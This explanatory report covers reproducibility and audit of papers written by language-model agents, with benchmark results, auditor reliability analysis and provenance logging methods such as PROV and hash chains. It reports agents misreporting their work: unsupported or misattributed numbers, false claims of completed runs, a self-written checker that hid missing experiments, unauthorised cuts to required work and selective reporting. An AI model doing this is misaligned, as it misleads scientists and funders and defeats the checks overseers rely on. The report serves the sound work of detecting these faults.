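# Reproducibility checks on scientific records produced by language-model agents

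## What an agent-written record contains and how it can be wrong

A reproducibility check tests whether other people can obtain a reported scientific result again, or at least trace it back to the work that produced it. Scientists developed these checks for papers written by people, but language-model agents now write papers too. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, execute it and act on the output. The more capable agents carry a study from the first idea to a formatted manuscript. Most readers see only the manuscript, but whether its numbers are credible depends on the rest of the record, which includes the code, configuration, logs and result files that the agent left behind.

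### From a question to a paper

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist. A person names a research area. The system proposes ideas, searches the literature and drops any idea that is too close to published work. For each remaining idea, it writes a plan and a script, then runs the script. If the script crashes, the system stores the error message, marks the attempt as buggy and may return later to repair it. If the script finishes, the system saves the measurements, plots them and has a model that can read images criticize the plots.

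New attempts branch off from earlier ones through four stages: a working prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations, in which the system removes one component at a time to see what each contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt, and the next stage starts from it. The system also repeats experiments with new random seeds to calculate the mean and spread of the results. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of a model's training examples. A model then writes the paper from the stored results. The process typically takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

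The paper covers only part of what the system tried. A further step of text generation puts the numbers into the paper, and this step can place a correct value in the wrong sentence.

An invented case makes the files concrete. A plant researcher asks an agent whether a new way of training improves a program that recognizes diseased leaves in photographs. The agent's paper gives a test accuracy of 0.87, averaged over five seeds, against 0.84 for the ordinary way of training. On average, then, the program correctly labeled 87 of every 100 photographs that the agent had kept out of training. The agent's directory would hold roughly this:

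| Part of the record | What it holds in the leaf study |
|---|---|
| Paper | The figure of 0.87 and a description of the training method |
| Code | Scripts that load the photographs, train the program and compute its accuracy |
| Configuration | Settings, such as the seeds and the number of passes through the photographs |
| Logs | The printed output of each run, with times, errors and intermediate values |
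| Result files | The final accuracy of each run, under a label such as "test accuracy, seed 3" |
| Plan and transcript | What the agent set out to do, and every command it issued |

A run is one execution of an experiment with its code, data, settings and seed fixed. The provenance of the 0.87 is the documented chain from that number back to the runs, code and data that produced it.

Some systems do not keep what is listed in the last row of the table. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers, and defined a submission as the paper, the code and the execution logs. Their task descriptions could also require a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs, separate training logs for every seed, and a record of attempted work. These extra files help readers find out what the agent left out.

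### Three ways to get 0.87 again

Re-execution means running the original code on the original data. If the result is 0.87, the checker has learned only that the code produces that number. The script might still implement a different method from the one in the paper, or even contain a line that prints 0.87 whatever the photographs show.

Reproduction takes more work. A second team uses the original photographs but may write its own code from the paper's description. If that team also gets about 0.87, the description was complete enough to follow and the result does not depend on a quirk of the agent's script. Any flaws in the photographs remain, however, because the second team used the same ones.

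In a replication, the team collects new photographs, perhaps from another farm, and tests the claim again. If the new training method again did better by about the same amount, the result would support the claim about leaves, whereas the other two checks cover only one dataset.

Sources use these words differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" to mean obtaining consistent results with the same data and code, which this report calls re-execution. The "replication nodes" of The AI Scientist only repeat a run with new seeds. The National Academies also warn against reading too much into a failed replication. A rerun of the same code should in many cases agree almost to the last digit, but a replication can fail even when no one has made a mistake, for instance because the new farm grows a variety on which the disease looks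 different.

### Five faults behind one number

The 0.87 could mislead readers for several reasons besides fabrication, and different files would reveal them. People who comment on agent-written papers tend to call every misleading result fabrication, but Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond fabrication* that the word points to only one remedy, detecting invented numbers.

An agent may report a number, such as 0.87, that no run produced. The model may have made it up to fill a results section, or typed it into a script that prints it as output. A checker would search the result files and logs for the value, and the code for a place where it was typed in. A missing entry does not prove fabrication, because an agent can compute a value and fail to save it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found six numbers with no support in the agents' files. Some were quoted from earlier literature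 and some looked like quantities the agent had derived while writing, and the files alone did not justify calling any of the six fabricated. A full transcript could settle more of these cases because it shows whether any command returned the value.

Misattribution is harder to spot. The reported 0.87 does appear in the files, but it might be the accuracy of one seed, when the mean of the five is 0.85. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a paper that reported 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method, when it was the score of the baseline, the ordinary method it was meant to beat. In another paper, an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched nothing except a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Searching the files for a value doesn't help much, because the same number can appear in many places. In one agent's files, 0.1000 occurred 24 times. The checker needs the labels in the result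 files, which tie each value to a metric, a model and a seed. A reported number is traceable only if a recorded result supports it for the same quantity, experiment and metric.

A paper can also report the right number but describe a method that differs from the one used. For example, it may describe 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320, or a new component that the code defines but never calls. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists datasets that the code replaces with synthetic data or a small subset. To find such a mismatch, someone has to compare the code and configuration with the paper's method section and check the logs to see what ran. Rerunning the code can hide the mismatch, because the wrong method will produce the same number again. Shen and colleagues both read the code and rerun it, because code that matches the paper perfectly may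 not be the code that produced the reported result.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every statement in the paper is true. The agent tried forty versions of the training method, and the paper presents the best one, which scored 0.87 on the test photographs, as if it were the only one. Forty results will vary partly by chance, so the best score probably overstates how well the method works. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best for each dataset and disclosed this in passing or not at all. The logs and result files of the omitted runs contain the evidence, provided that the agent did not delete them.

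An experiment that never ran leaves no output files, so a reproducibility check needs the plan to detect that it is missing. One of the agents in Lee and colleagues' study, running on Claude Fable 5, planned to test four variants at two settings each, but its launch script listed them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from that script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

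In the last case, the record accurately describes a badly designed experiment. The photographer took several pictures of each leaf, and the agent divided the pictures at random, so the same leaves appear in both the training and test sets. The program can score well by recognizing leaves from the training set. The paper, code, logs and results all agree, and re-execution and reproduction both return 0.87. A careful reader who knows the subject could find the fault by reading the script that divides the data together with the photographs' file names. Otherwise, finding it requires a replication on new leaves. Tracing numbers to files will not reveal the fault. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that their own tracing method shows only that the recorded files support a number and does not establish whether the experiment was sound.

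One paper can have several of these faults. In Lee and colleagues' study, 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check, many of them in more than one way.

### What changes when the author is an agent

Human papers suffer from all five faults. What differs is the material that a checker has to work with, and the amount of it.

Human researchers make many decisions that they never record, but an agent works by reading and writing text, so every instruction and abandoned attempt already exists as text that can be saved. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, call such research "born digital" and argue that capturing the whole process adds almost no overhead. The paper alone is a poor substitute for that record. They checked 8,921 expert-written requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of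 them.

Developers do not necessarily publish the records they could keep, so the advantage of having an agent write the record is still largely potential. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% with the seeds or execution traces that a checker needs to reproduce a run. Shen and colleagues started from 188 agent-generated repositories (project folders of code and related files) and set aside 92 that could not be verified, 79 of them because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable.

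Agents also produce records quickly and in large numbers. The 135 submissions in Lee and colleagues' study took 1,943 hours of running time, or about 14 hours each. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its system needs an average of 2.5 days to improve on one existing paper. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy, concludes that the field can now generate candidate discoveries faster than it can verify them. Verification is limited by expert attention and new physical experiments, which do not scale. Automated grading is much faster, taking 63 hours for all 135 submissions, about 3% of the time it took to write them.

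A reader who wonders why a human team dropped seed 3 can write to the team, but once an agent's session has ended, a fresh copy of the same model has no memory of it and can only read the files or guess. To address this, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses separate "audit agents" that work from saved snapshots of the work and its provenance to clarify experimental details for scientists, find the code behind a step and reproduce results. Their answers are reconstructions and can be no better than the files that the first agent saved.

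Finally, many records come from a few models. The AI Scientist's template-free version, which writes its own starting code, relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic for nearly everything from ideas to review. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra wrote fifteen of the submissions and graded all 135. A bad practice that would be limited to one person in a human laboratory can recur across thousands of papers written by the same model. A checker built on that model may share the flaw, which would make its agreement with the record weaker evidence than it seems.

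### Who relies on the record

Preprint servers post papers before peer review, so a false result reaches readers before any correction does. Checking submissions to journals and conferences takes reviewers' time, and Yamada and colleagues warn that automated papers could overwhelm peer review. One of the three manuscripts they submitted to a machine-learning workshop scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, though they withdrew it as planned. Corrections also damage reputations. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recount how a widely cited result in autonomous materials discovery lost its main claims to novelty because the "novel" compounds were new only to the prediction software, and one had leaked in from the training data.

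A false number starts to harm funders and laboratories when someone acts on it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of producing a hypothesis is falling toward zero while the cost of testing it physically is not. An agent can write a false 0.87 in hours, and a team might spend a season in the fields because of it.

Other agents use published results as the starting point for new work. If a published baseline is false, later agents measure their methods against it. Omissions can also be expensive, because an agent that doesn't know which approaches failed may pay to try them again. Liu and colleagues analyzed 24,008 agent runs on a set of research-engineering tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent.

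### Describing how good a check is

A check's sensitivity is the share of faulty records that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound records that it wrongly flags. Neither figure means much without the other, because a check that flags every record has perfect sensitivity but is useless. The base rate is the share of records of a given kind that are faulty before anyone checks them. When the base rate is very low, even a good check can raise mostly false alarms.

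Whether a false alarm or a missed error is worse depends on who is harmed. A funder about to pay for a field trial may accept many false alarms to avoid relying on one false result, while a preprint server that rejects sound papers wrongs their authors. Both can make mistakes by treating unconfirmed numbers as flagged. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' tracing method left many numbers unconfirmed, but human annotators judged most of them to be traceable.

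## Audits of finished papers written by agents

In an audit, a person or a language model checks whether a finished paper and the files behind it meet a list of criteria, such as whether the code implements the method the paper describes. A language model that does this is called an auditor model. Audits published since 2025 have found serious faults in a large share of agent-written papers, but the shares are hard to compare because each group of researchers counted something different.

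The benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026 allows the closest look because they released the agents' files and the auditor's reasons for its verdicts, so other researchers can check the audit. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, not even the 21 that passed the integrity check.

### Fifteen problems without an answer key

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed fifteen problems that follow up on their own papers. To their knowledge, nobody had published these follow-ups. The problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and an agent can work on all of them with code alone. In some, the agent must beat an existing method. About half are exploratory. For example, an agent might have to decide which experiment would show where a simulation stops being valid, and then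 run it.

Because nobody knows the answers to the problems, Lee and colleagues asked each scientist what a follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 drafted a task description and grading criteria from the replies, and the scientists made 112 edits. One problem asks for a quantum simulation of waves in a plasma and a comparison with the classical equations. An edit to its criteria requires the classical values to come from a separate, logged computation, so that an agent can't adjust them until they match its simulation.

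The criteria cover integrity, completeness and scientific success. Integrity criteria concern whether a reader can believe the paper, for example whether its numbers can be traced to the logs. A submission is complete if it contains every required file and section, and successful if it reaches the scientist's goals. The agents had all of these criteria in advance, along with the original paper's code and data and internet access, and they had no deadline. Whenever an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds.

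GPT-6 Astra, the auditor model, graded each submission four times. A criterion counted as met only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings, and a submission had to meet every integrity criterion to pass the integrity check.

### What the auditor found

In most of the 114 failures, the paper did not match the rest of the record. The paper and the code differed in 90 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed in 68. These counts overlap. Less often, the agent used held-out data during development (23 submissions), which makes a later test on that data too easy. Fifteen submissions misreported baseline results, and two presented typed-in values as computed results.

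The agents differed greatly:

| Agent | Passed integrity check (of 15) | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict evidence | False claims of completed work | Integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 65.3% |
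| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 54.4% |

Six agents failed on every paper, while GPT-6 Astra failed on four of fifteen (27%), so the overall failure rate of 84% describes no agent well. With only fifteen papers, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's failure rate is wide, from about 8% to 55%.

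Requiring submissions to meet every criterion explains few of the failures. Lee and colleagues also counted the submissions that met at least 90% of the integrity criteria. By that standard, 31 would pass instead of 21, and all ten additional passes would come from the three agents that already had some.

Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity check and are credible accounts of the work, but none of the 135 met all of the scientists' conditions for success. Eighty-three missed the scientific targets, and 128 lacked files or records that the task required. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete.

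Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke the auditor's 540 gradings down into individual criteria. The combined verdicts cover 2,376 integrity criteria, or about 18 per submission, of which 469 failed. They sorted the criteria by subject:

| What the criterion checks | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| The code matches the paper | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses changes to what the task held fixed | 32% |
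| The agent kept to the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| The agent carried out the work it claims | 26% |
| Baselines are reported honestly | 8% |
| Results are not selectively reported | 5% |
| Values are not hard-coded | 1% |

The 52% is a share of criteria, whereas the 90 submissions in which paper and code differed are two-thirds of all submissions. A submission counts toward the 90 if it fails at least one such criterion.

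According to the auditor's written reasons, the papers resembled the work but did not match it. One paper reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Another said that all conditions followed the same schedule, but the logs showed different ones. A third described a model term that the final simulation never applied. A wrong seed count may not change the conclusion, but a missing term could overturn it, and the failure rates do not distinguish between these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who labeled individual numbers by hand, also found that most of the unsupported ones were misattributed.

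The 5% figure for selective reporting is harder to trust. An auditor can find an omitted run only if it left a trace, and most submissions lacked some of the required records. InnovationEval, a 2026 study by the research organization Epoch AI, used transcripts of the agents' work, which preserve more of what they tried. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that, according to the transcripts, the agents knew they were submitting only their best runs. After the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained. Selective reporting can therefore account for most of a result, even though Lee and colleagues' auditor rarely recorded it.

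### How the paper and the work come apart

To find out why submissions failed, Lee and colleagues read the transcripts of 64 of them. This part of their analysis still uses an earlier set of 105 submissions. Their list of the 64 omits two of the nine agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the counts mostly describe the weaker agents.

In 58 of the 64, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement and documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it cut required work without permission. Lee and colleagues chose these three behaviors beforehand and had Claude Opus 5 look for them. Three of the researchers then reviewed all 192 labels, agreeing at once on 156 and settling the other 36 by discussion.

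In one of the 58 cases, Claude Fable 5's completion checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs were missing. The agent kept using the checker in later reviews, so each review could confirm the same incomplete list. GLM-5.3 wrote a final check with 21 tests, one of which confirmed that the PDF had eleven pages. All 21 passed, even though the task required the paper to describe its method before the results and the paper did not.

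Agents often cut work because they expected it to take too long. One task, which had no deadline, called for an image-processing experiment with 64 filters. GLM-5.3 estimated that the runs would take 30 hours, used 16 filters on fewer and smaller images, and then certified the required experiment as done. On the plasma problem, an agent tried the separate classical computation many times before it substituted a reference based on a different model. Lee and colleagues note that the transcript shows real effort and does not establish deception.

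Some of these papers would not mislead a careful reader. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline with a fifth of the data held back but lost to it on the full dataset. The method also did worse on three other materials. The agent stopped improving the method before the scientist got the result, but its paper reported these limitations.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, observed code departing from the plan while an agent was still working. They tried four times to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for the experiments. In one attempt, the plan combined two existing methods in a new way. When training ran into time limits after only 1% of its steps, the coding agent replaced the new method with a simpler standard one and described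 the change as more efficient and in line with current research. In other cases, the coding agent chose its own settings instead of those in the plan. If a paper then describes the planned method, it will contain the same kind of mismatch that Lee and colleagues found in 90 submissions.

Long runs do not seem to cause integrity failures, for example by making agents lose track of their records. Submissions that failed the integrity check had a median running time of 9.2 hours, against 2.3 hours for those that passed. The association disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the problem, because weaker agents tended to run longer.

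### How far the failure rate depends on the auditor

A failure rate depends on the auditor as well as the papers. GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times and was fairly consistent, with integrity verdicts that differed between gradings for only 11 of them. But this is weak evidence of accuracy, since an auditor can repeat the same mistake in all four gradings.

Lee and colleagues compared the auditor with human experts. They gave each original paper's author three anonymous follow-ups and asked whether each had met its goal, what its main weaknesses were, and how its quality compared with the original's. The researchers then split the answers into separate criticisms and looked for the same criticisms in the auditor's verdicts. The auditor agreed with all 41 criticisms about missed goals. The grading criteria covered 94% of the 133 weaknesses the experts raised, and the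 auditor agreed with the experts on 83% of those.

The comparison with experts supports the verdicts on scientific success more than those on integrity, because none of the three questions covered whether the paper matched the code and logs. The comparison also started from faults that the experts had found, so it roughly measures the auditor's sensitivity. It cannot show how often the auditor flags sound work, and readers need that rate to judge how many of the 114 failures reflect faulty papers.

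Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions, criteria and grading code. The results give some idea of how much the verdicts could vary between auditors. Opus 5.5 passed 12 submissions on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the same 30. The two agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Opus 5.5 passed seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed. On individual integrity criteria they agreed 81% of the time, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because both auditors passed most criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38.

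A small difference in strictness doubled the number of passes. On average, Opus 5.5 failed 5.4 percentage points fewer of the criteria for each submission, or about one criterion in eighteen. Because one failed criterion fails the whole submission, even an auditor with a low error rate can fail many flawless submissions. If an auditor wrongly failed 3% of criteria, each independently, a flawless submission with eighteen criteria would fail about 42% of the time. Combining four gradings removes some random mistakes but does not help when the auditor always misreads a criterion.

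The true pass rate for all 135 submissions is not necessarily twice as high. Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately included up to two passing submissions from each agent that had any, left out submissions with very large directories, and had Opus 5.5 grade most of the 30 only once. The second auditor also ran in different software and had different access to the files. Nobody has settled the disagreements by hand, so it is unknown which auditor was right more often. The more lenient auditor still failed 18 of the 30.

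There is also a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI makes the official auditor as well as the two agents with the most passes, and one of those agents is the same model as the auditor. If favoritism explained their lead, an auditor from another company should have reduced or reversed it. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic makes, ranked the agents' makers in the same order:

| Makers of the agents | Criteria failed by GPT-6 Astra | Criteria failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
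|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. In a deterministic check, which uses fixed code and no language model, the numbers in the two OpenAI agents' papers were also the easiest to trace. OpenAI's lead therefore probably reflects a real difference between the records, though part of it may be due to the different software the agents ran in. Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, which is consistent with favoritism, but with 30 submissions the difference could be due to chance.

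The auditor applied only about 2.4 criteria per submission to check whether numbers trace to recorded results. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process contained an average of about 147 numbers that a checker might try to trace. The auditor probably checked the headline results and skipped most of the others, so a submission can pass with many numbers unchecked.

### What other audits counted

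In MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, Chen and colleagues let agents choose their own machine-learning ideas. They found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the coding-agent tasks, according to Lee and colleagues. The closeness to 84% is probably a coincidence. The 80% combines invented results with results that are invalid for other reasons, and it describes an older generation of agents. The 84% includes any submission that failed at least one integrity criterion, even if all its results were genuine.

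Earlier evaluations of The AI Scientist found cruder faults. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it twelve times on the topic of energy-saving recommender systems. Papoyan reports in *AI Scientist in Practice* that coding errors crashed five of the runs. The finished papers had duplicated sections, missing figures, some inconsistent numbers and a placeholder instead of conclusions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the evaluators also found invented numerical results and experiments that did not support the conclusions.

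Papoyan, a student at the University of Siegen, repeated the exercise with eight runs, three of which failed, and read the five resulting papers. All five ideas were already known, although the system had labeled four of them as new. None of the papers included a test of whether its improvements could be due to chance. These runs used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and started from a code template, so the results are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

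The comparison suggests that as agents get better at producing complete papers, more of the remaining faults may be visible only in the files. Someone who sees only the PDF can spot a placeholder or a repeated section, but can't tell that an agent ran nine seeds instead of ten, or that the code never used part of the method.

In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research quality by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers and having the original authors judge the results. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, the agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that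 an agent can do the technical work and still not produce what a specialist would accept.

### Why these rates do not describe papers in circulation

In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, every submission went to the auditor. Outside a benchmark, people decide which papers to keep and publish. Trehan and Chopra abandoned three of their four attempts. They and the coding agent edited the remaining paper twice, the second time to tone down its claims. The paper then passed a code audit, and a conference for AI-authored work accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions. An audit of only the accepted papers would have missed the three failures. Selection can also make published papers worse if people discard honest negative results and keep whichever run looks most impressive.

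Some of the faults that Lee and colleagues counted exist only because of the benchmark's rules. For example, agents could depart from a stated plan only because the benchmark required one, and most papers make no such commitment. On the other hand, the agents were instructed to make every number traceable to a log. Without that instruction, an agent might keep worse records, and its paper could contain more errors that mislead readers.

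The fifteen problems are also all computational, so the audit provides no evidence about faulty instruments or contaminated samples. The auditor had access to each agent's working directory. Many published papers come without the code or logs, so an auditor could not apply most of the same criteria to them.

None of these studies supports an estimate of how many agent-written papers in circulation are faulty. Such an estimate would require researchers to draw papers at random from a preprint server or journal, obtain their files, and use an auditor whose error rates they knew.

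## Recording how each result was produced

An auditor can compare a paper with the agent's logs only if the logs exist, and most submissions in Lee and colleagues' benchmark were missing some of the required records. Recreating such records later is unreliable, because by then the agent may have edited the script, overwritten the results or updated a software library. Software therefore has to record how each number was produced while the agent is working.

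### What the record needs to contain

Suppose that the 0.87 in the leaf study is genuine. A stranger could trace it back to the photographs if the record contained these items:

| Item | Entry in the leaf study | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | The exact set of photographs and the list that divides them into training and test sets | Someone may have added or relabeled photographs since the run |
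| Code commit | The identifier of the saved snapshot of the code that ran | A checker may read a script that the agent changed afterward |
| Environment | Operating system, library versions and type of processor | A newer library may give a different accuracy |
| Seed | 3, for the third of the five runs | A rerun makes different random choices |
| Settings | For example, 400 passes through the photographs | Nobody can check the paper's description of the training |
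| Model version and prompts | The language model's exact name and settings, and every instruction it received | Nobody can tell which choices the researcher made and which the agent made |
| Tool calls | Every command, with its inputs, output and errors | Abandoned runs disappear |
| Raw output | The program's answer for each test photograph | A checker cannot recalculate the accuracy |
| Link to the paper | A pointer from the sentence to the file that holds the mean of the five runs | A checker has to search the files for 0.87 |

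Some of these items are easy to save at the wrong moment. If an agent edits its script and runs it without committing the change, the log will contain a valid commit identifier for code that did not produce the result. The software that starts the run can prevent this by refusing to start with uncommitted changes, or by storing those changes with the run.

Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, recommend recording whether each number or claim comes from the literature, the user, a measurement, a simulation or a calculation based on other values. They also want every numerical claim to be traceable to code that ran, because language models sometimes invent numbers or get comparisons wrong when they do the arithmetic themselves. Source labels might have shown the origin of the six unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues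 found.

### Hashes, timestamps and append-only logs

Someone could still change the record later, and several tools make these changes easier to detect. One is a content hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Identical files always give the same string, and changing one pixel of a photograph gives a different one. With a modern hash function, there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the log contains the hash of the test photographs, a reader who downloads them can confirm that they are the ones the log refers to. A matching hash doesn't show that the photographs are labeled correctly, and a hash can't restore a deleted file.

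An ordinary timestamp comes from the computer's own clock, which its owner can change. A stronger method is to send the file's hash to an outside service, which signs it together with the time. The signature shows that the file existed by that time. An agent could use this to show that it wrote its plan before a logged run. But the agent could still have tried the experiment beforehand without logging it, or registered ten plans and revealed only the one that worked.

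*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes an append-only log for research agents, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. If an agent withdraws a claim, the original stays in the log and a later entry records the withdrawal.

Whoever runs the log may still be able to edit the file. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing entry 12 breaks the link to entry 13 and exposes the edit. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, or delete the last fifty entries and leave a valid shorter chain. To rule this out, the operator has to deposit the latest hash regularly with someone else. Digital signatures can show which key signed an entry but not whether the entry is true, and none of these methods can reveal an event that nobody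 logged.

Few agent systems seem to have such protection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to agent records. The descriptions of the logging and provenance systems it compared did not mention tamper evidence, signing or attestation, in which a trusted party or device vouches for a record. Readers of those logs therefore have to trust whoever holds them.

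### One result as a PROV graph

Laboratories that save all of this in their own formats will find it hard to read one another's records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a common vocabulary. W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, publishes technical standards for the web, and its provenance model, PROV, applies to any field. It describes the history of a thing with three types of object:

- An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a photograph, a script or a sentence.
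- An activity takes place over time and uses, changes or produces entities. Training a program is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. In PROV, the word covers people and organizations as well as software, so the plant researcher and the language-model agent are both agents.

Named relations connect these objects. For the 0.87, a small graph would contain the following statements:

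- Test run 3 *used* the test photographs, the evaluation script, the configuration and the program trained with seed 3.
- Accuracy file 3 *wasGeneratedBy* test run 3. The other four seeds have the same pair of statements.
- The averaging step *used* the five accuracy files.
- The summary file, which contains 0.87, *wasGeneratedBy* the averaging step.
- The sentence in the paper *wasDerivedFrom* the summary file.
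- The test runs and the averaging step *wasAssociatedWith* the language-model agent.
- The language-model agent *actedOnBehalfOf* the plant researcher.

A reader who doubts the sentence can follow the relations back to the summary file, the five runs and finally the photographs. If someone discovers that forty photographs have the wrong labels, they can search the graph forward from those photographs to find every result that depends on them.

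Derivation is harder to record than use. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. An agent may open both the summary file and the baseline's results while writing, and a list of opened files will not show which of them supplied the 0.87. In PROV, the people or software that create the graph decide when a derivation exists.

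Even a correct derivation does not mean the evidence supports the sentence. The agent could read 0.87 in the summary file and write that the method works on every crop. A computer can log that an activity used a file, but a person or a model has to compare the sentence with the file's contents to judge whether the file supports it. For this reason, as Wang and colleagues point out, PROV has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts."

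### Linking a paper to its code

*Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, 2024) presents data-to-paper, a system for studies of existing datasets that creates such links in finished papers. It guides language models through 17 steps, from exploring the data to assembling the manuscript. The models write the analysis code, but data-to-paper runs it and controls which earlier results each later step receives, so it can trace the numbers that the models cite.

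In a linked manuscript, a reader can click on a number to reach the table it came from, then follow links to the output file behind the table and the lines of code that produced the file. If the agent changed a value while writing, for example by converting a coefficient into a percentage, a notes appendix gives the formula. The log files also let data-to-paper replay a run and generate the same manuscript. A new run on the same data, however, produced a different analysis and paper, because the underlying models are not deterministic.

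Ifargan and colleagues checked the system's papers by hand:

| Task, without human help | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question about a health survey or about politicians' Twitter network | 10 | 8 had no major errors |
| Reproduce a published study of a treatment policy for newborns | 10 | All analyses were correct, but 2 papers misinterpreted results |
| Reproduce a published comparison of many models for setting the depth of children's breathing tubes | 10 | 90% had errors |
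| Make the same comparison with fewer models | 10 for each of two versions | 10–20% had errors |

On a more complicated dataset of infections among health workers, the system merged files incorrectly or mishandled time intervals. With only a few short comments from a person, it produced correct papers on the difficult tasks.

These error rates apply to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to current agents. They also do not measure whether the links help, because Ifargan and colleagues added the links after producing these manuscripts. However, the errors suggest where links would be useful. In all ten papers in the first row, the tables correctly reported the output of the analysis. One of the two faulty papers drew conclusions that went beyond its data, and the other relied on a mistaken analysis. A link from the second paper's conclusion would have led the reader through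 an accurate table to the faulty code, but the reader would still have had to recognize the fault.

### Recording claims as well as files

Links in data-to-paper start from numbers, while Yin and colleagues' proposal would give every scientific claim its own log entry, including claims without numbers, such as "this material is new." The entry would point to the evidence and could also specify which value the agent read and what comparison it made. A checker's verdict would be a separate entry that records the checker's version, so a later checker could add a different verdict without erasing the first.

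In one of their examples, a draft contains an invented value of 87.4. The log has an entry for this claim, linked to the results of run 7. A checking program finds 84.7 in those results and records a failure. A reviewer can then list every failed claim without reading thousands of model calls, and can see which draft introduced the error and whether a later draft repeated it.

The proposal also covers evidence that agents leave out. The log records each time an agent rejects a candidate or selects one for the paper. If the agent in the leaf study tried forty versions of its method and reported one, the other 39 would remain visible in the log. Every claim in the final paper would have to link to evidence or a failed verification, or be explicitly labeled "unsupported."

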